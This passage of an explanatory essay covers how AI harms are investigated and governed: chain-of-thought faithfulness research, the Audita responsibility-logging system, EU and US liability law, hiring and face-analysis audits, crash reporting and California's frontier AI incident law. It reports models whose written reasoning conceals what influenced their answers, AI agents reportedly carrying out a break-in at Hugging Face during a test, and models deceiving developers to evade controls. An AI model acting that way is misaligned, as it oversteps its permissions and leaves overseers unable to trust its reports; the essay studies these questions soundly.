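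In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions to test whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Those models are old by now, but an investigator still can't assume that the reasoning a model writes before it acts gives the real cause of its action. Running the model again without the customer's note would be a better test.

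### Records that could support a finding of cause

A rerun is useful only if investigators can trust the record they start from. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, point out that engineers built existing logs for debugging. These logs don't establish who wrote an entry, which entry came first or whether any are missing. Those gaps usually don't stop an engineer from finding a bug, but they let a company accused of injuring somebody dispute any entry that hurts its case.

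Audita is a system for recording and analysing what happens when AI agents, robots and people work together. Its records have four properties:

- Each participant signs its messages with a secret key, so nobody else can forge them.
- Each message cites the earlier messages it responds to and states the effect it should have.
- The system regularly publishes a code calculated from all recent messages, so anyone can detect later changes.
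- Investigators can run the same models again with particular messages changed or removed.

The analysis first discards any command whose effect never reached the accident. It then looks for the smallest group of messages that, if changed, would have prevented the harm. If this group contains X messages, and changing them works only while W other messages stay as they were, the responsibility of each sender in the group is

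1 / (X + W)

A sender who belongs to several such groups gets the highest of these values.

Hu and colleagues' formula assigned zero contribution to each of the two plug-ins that leaked the same confidential file. In Audita, the smallest group of messages whose removal would have stopped the leak contains both, so X is 2, W is 0 and each plug-in's responsibility is one half. That seems a much better answer, but these numbers don't have to add up to one, so a court couldn't use them directly to divide damages.

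Under Audita, a participant is culpable only if it contributed to the harm and broke a duty registered in advance. Better records can't settle what those duties should be, and the findings depend heavily on them. When Du and Chen kept the facts of each incident the same and changed only the duties, the finding of culpability changed in about 70% of cases.

Du and Chen tested Audita on language models working together on school mathematics problems, and on simulated robot accidents based on 42 real ones. On the mathematics problems, Audita's total error in assigning responsibility was 0.16, compared with 0.59 for a language model that read the log and judged who was at fault. In the 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita assigned no blame, while the language-model judges assigned blame every time, even though they could answer "none". Forged entries in an unsigned log led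 to a finding against an innocent participant in all 450 trials, but had no effect on the signed log because they failed its checks.

Few companies could get these results today. An exact rerun requires a fixed copy of the model, which a deployer usually doesn't have if it rents the model from a developer over the internet. The deployer can still repeat the event many times and estimate the probabilities. A reduced version of Audita, tested on a set of ordinary logs without any reruns, found the responsible agent 41% of the time, no better than the language-model judges. Investigators also miss any influence that passes outside the recorded channel.

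Repairs chosen with Audita's help prevented 2.4 times as much simulated physical harm as random repairs, which is the most relevant result for prevention. This is encouraging, though a competent engineer would also do better than choosing at random. The repairs also prevent harm only if someone makes them, and Audita does not give anyone a reason to do so.

### Software as a product

European liability law may soon give companies such a reason. Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. A victim has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent.

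The directive defines software, including AI, as a product. A company that sells an AI agent under its own name is liable for defects in it, and the developer of the underlying model can also be liable if the model is the defective component. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplied it as part of a business. When several companies are liable, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. But the companies may then divide the cost among themselves, and each may again bear too little to make a precaution worthwhile.

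Victims will find it easier to get evidence. If a claimant presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

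In Shavell's formula, these rules raise q, the firm's chance of having to pay. They could also weaken its incentive to keep poor logs. Under the directive's preamble, failing to equip a product with legally required logging counts as breaking a mandatory safety rule. A company whose product lacks this logging could therefore face a presumption that the product was defective.

But this works only if the law requires the logs, and the EU has postponed the AI Act's logging duty until at least December 2027. Until then, a company whose AI agent kept no log could say that it had no evidence to disclose and had broken no rule. The claimant could still rely on the presumption for technically complex products, but unfortunately the liability rules start a year before the logging rules that would make them more effective.

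The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that the directive does not cover money an AI agent loses, and reports that JPMorgan leaves such losses to the customer. If a defective agent deleted a hospital record that listed a drug allergy and the patient died, the family could claim against the manufacturer. The retailer whose agent deleted its customer records could not claim, because it used that data for business.

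A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict this defence. AI developers could try to use it whenever a model does something nobody predicted. Perhaps a court should ask, much as Thompson does about executives, whether anyone could have discovered that the model was prone to that kind of error.

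### Harm outside the directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. It would have covered deployers as well as developers, and could have helped with claims that don't involve a defective product, such as discrimination in hiring. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

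In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. The Product Liability Directive exempts a manufacturer that hasn't yet put the product on the market or into service, so it might not cover a break-in like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face during a test.

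*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some members of the European Parliament want to bring back AI liability rules, but its centrist parties disagree about whether to do so. Supporters reject the idea that liability is bad for innovation. One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

The United States relies more heavily on lawsuits. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers them to new safety rules, but that experts doubt current law covers AI agents that go rogue. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds important gaps in liability for harm by agents, especially for the companies that develop the models. Negligence is hard to prove when no court has decided how much care a developer must take.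 Victims who lost only money often can't recover it from a company they had no contract with, and any contract they did have may exclude liability. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product.

One promising liability case was settled before other developers could learn much from it about what the law requires of them. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot her son had used before he killed himself. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026.

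Courts have found it easier to hold deployers liable. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had given wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

German courts have applied older law to false statements by AI. In September 2025, a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. The same month, a Frankfurt court considered a complaint by an association of doctors that one of Google's AI summaries was wrong about an operation. The court accepted that a false summary could break competition law but found that this one, read as a whole, was not false. An order like the one in Hamburg can correct one statement after somebody complains. It gives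 a company a reason to make its other answers more accurate only if the company expects many such complaints or large damages.

### Which rules have left evidence

The EU's rules have not been in force long enough for anyone to measure their effects. Some American rules and one series of public audits have a longer record:

| Rule or audit | What people have found | What the evidence concerns |
|---|---|---|
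| EU AI Act's logging and reporting duties | Too early to tell | – |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Too early to tell | – |
| New York City's hiring-audit law | Few employers publish audits | Compliance |
| Public audits of face analysis | Error rates fell | Corrected systems |
| US crash reporting for automated vehicles | One false report, several recalls | Compliance and corrected systems |
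| California's incident reporting for frontier AI | No public results yet | – |

Nobody has yet shown that any of them reduced harm.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose between job candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

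The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. However, Local Law 144 only requires employers to publish the ratio. They may keep using a tool with a low ratio, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

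Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to candidates. The students found audits from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool plays a large enough part in the decision. Employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that publishes nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell which explanation is true.

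The city did not find out either. A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible for enforcing the law relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. One reason may be that many complaints didn't get through. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Rejected candidates may also not know that software was involved, particularly if the employer didn't post the notice.

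The department checked 32 companies and found one that was not complying. The Comptroller's auditors later reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The companies' records had not changed, so the difference came from how carefully each group examined them.

An employer with a bad audit result has good reason not to publish it, because a ratio of 0.6 would give rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. Not publishing risks a fine of $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day counts as a separate violation, so the total could become substantial, but only if the city noticed. The published results are therefore probably better than those of the average tool.

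All of this evidence is about compliance. Nobody seems to have measured whether the law led employers to replace biased tools or hire more fairly. A study could compare hiring in New York with hiring elsewhere, but it would probably find little effect because so few employers appear to have taken part.

### Public audits of face analysis

Researchers with no legal power got better results when they named companies and published their error rates. In the 2018 *Gender Shades* audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries to test software that guesses whether a person is male or female. The software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ made hardly any mistakes on lighter-skinned men but many on darker-skinned women.

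Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test about seven months after the results had become public. They also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
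| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The second audit is good evidence that the companies in the first one corrected their systems. All three had improved a great deal, while Amazon and Kairos, audited for the first time, did about as badly as the others had at the start. If the whole industry had been improving at the same rate anyway, Amazon and Kairos should have done better. But Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for those two companies, which might also have improved. And because the second audit used the same photographs as the first, a company could have tuned its software to faces like these without improving as much on others.

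The audit had advantages over New York's. The researchers chose the companies, measured the errors themselves and published the results whether or not the companies liked them. Customers could easily compare the products, and the companies knew how to reduce the errors, for instance by training on more varied faces.

It is less clear whether fewer people were harmed. Guessing a person's sex wrongly is a different error from matching their face to the wrong name in a police database, which has led to wrongful arrests. Amazon disputed the audit partly on these grounds. In June 2020, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a federal law. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely. The audits had given campaigners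 strong arguments, but the companies made these announcements during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the decisions can't be attributed to the audits alone. Police forces could still buy facial recognition from other companies.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so companies cannot leave out cases where the system handed control to the driver at the last moment.

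NHTSA published its first results a year later. Companies had reported 392 crashes with driver-assistance systems in about ten months, 273 of them involving Teslas. They also reported 130 crashes with more fully automated vehicles, 62 of them from Waymo. These numbers don't show whose cars were most dangerous, because NHTSA did not know how far each company's cars had driven with the systems on. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while many other manufacturers find out only if a customer complains. A company with better records therefore has more crashes to report, and the public punishes it for those records if people compare the totals without knowing this.

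The best-known case of false reporting involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. It later paid $1.5 million to the agency and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report.

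Cruise had already suffered much more from the accident itself. California suspended its permits within weeks, partly because officials said the company had not shown them the full video. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. The reporting rule helped punish the cover-up, but the accident was so public that it would have been known without the rule.

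Crash reports were more useful for finding faults that nobody would have noticed from one accident. In May 2024, based partly on crash reports, NHTSA began investigating why Waymo's cars had repeatedly hit gates, chains and similar barriers at low speed. Waymo updated its software that November, and in May 2025 it formally recalled 1,212 cars because of at least 16 such collisions, none of which had injured anyone. Waymo already knew about the crashes and might have fixed the fault without an investigation.

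The reports also contributed to NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which began in August 2021 after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. The agency eventually examined 956 crashes. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and changed the software to make drivers pay more attention. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the change was adequate, citing crashes in cars that already had it.

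Crash reporting has helped regulators get systems corrected. Its effect on injuries is unknown because the reporting order applied to every company at once, leaving no comparison group, and nobody had collected the same data before. Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team largely from Waymo, found that Waymo's driverless cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Mandatory reports make such claims easier for outsiders to check. But Waymo's engineering could account for the whole difference, so the finding doesn't show that reporting reduced injuries.

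In June 2025, NHTSA relaxed the order so that companies no longer have to report some less serious crashes. This saves them work, but a fall in reports after that date doesn't mean the cars became safer. The agency may also miss minor collisions like Waymo's, which can reveal a fault before it hurts someone.

### Incident reports for frontier AI

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required companies that train the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have to alert the authorities within 24 hours. Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

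The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count.

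The break-in at Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone. Whether OpenAI had to report it under this law would therefore depend mainly on whether its agents had deceived the company in the sense the law requires, which lawyers could dispute. Yet it was the sort of near miss that aviation authorities try hard to collect reports of. A developer may report such an incident voluntarily, but the law doesn't offer the kind of protection from penalties that encouraged Danish pilots to report.

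The reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027, so the public can't yet see how many incidents developers have reported or whether the reports led anyone to change a model. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the break-in, but it had plenty of other motives, so there is no good reason to credit the reporting law.

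As in aviation, a count of reports won't show whether the law works. A record of what each developer corrected and whether the same kind of incident happened again would be more useful. The state could publish this without naming the developer, as NASA does with pilots, but there are so few companies that readers could often guess which one it was.
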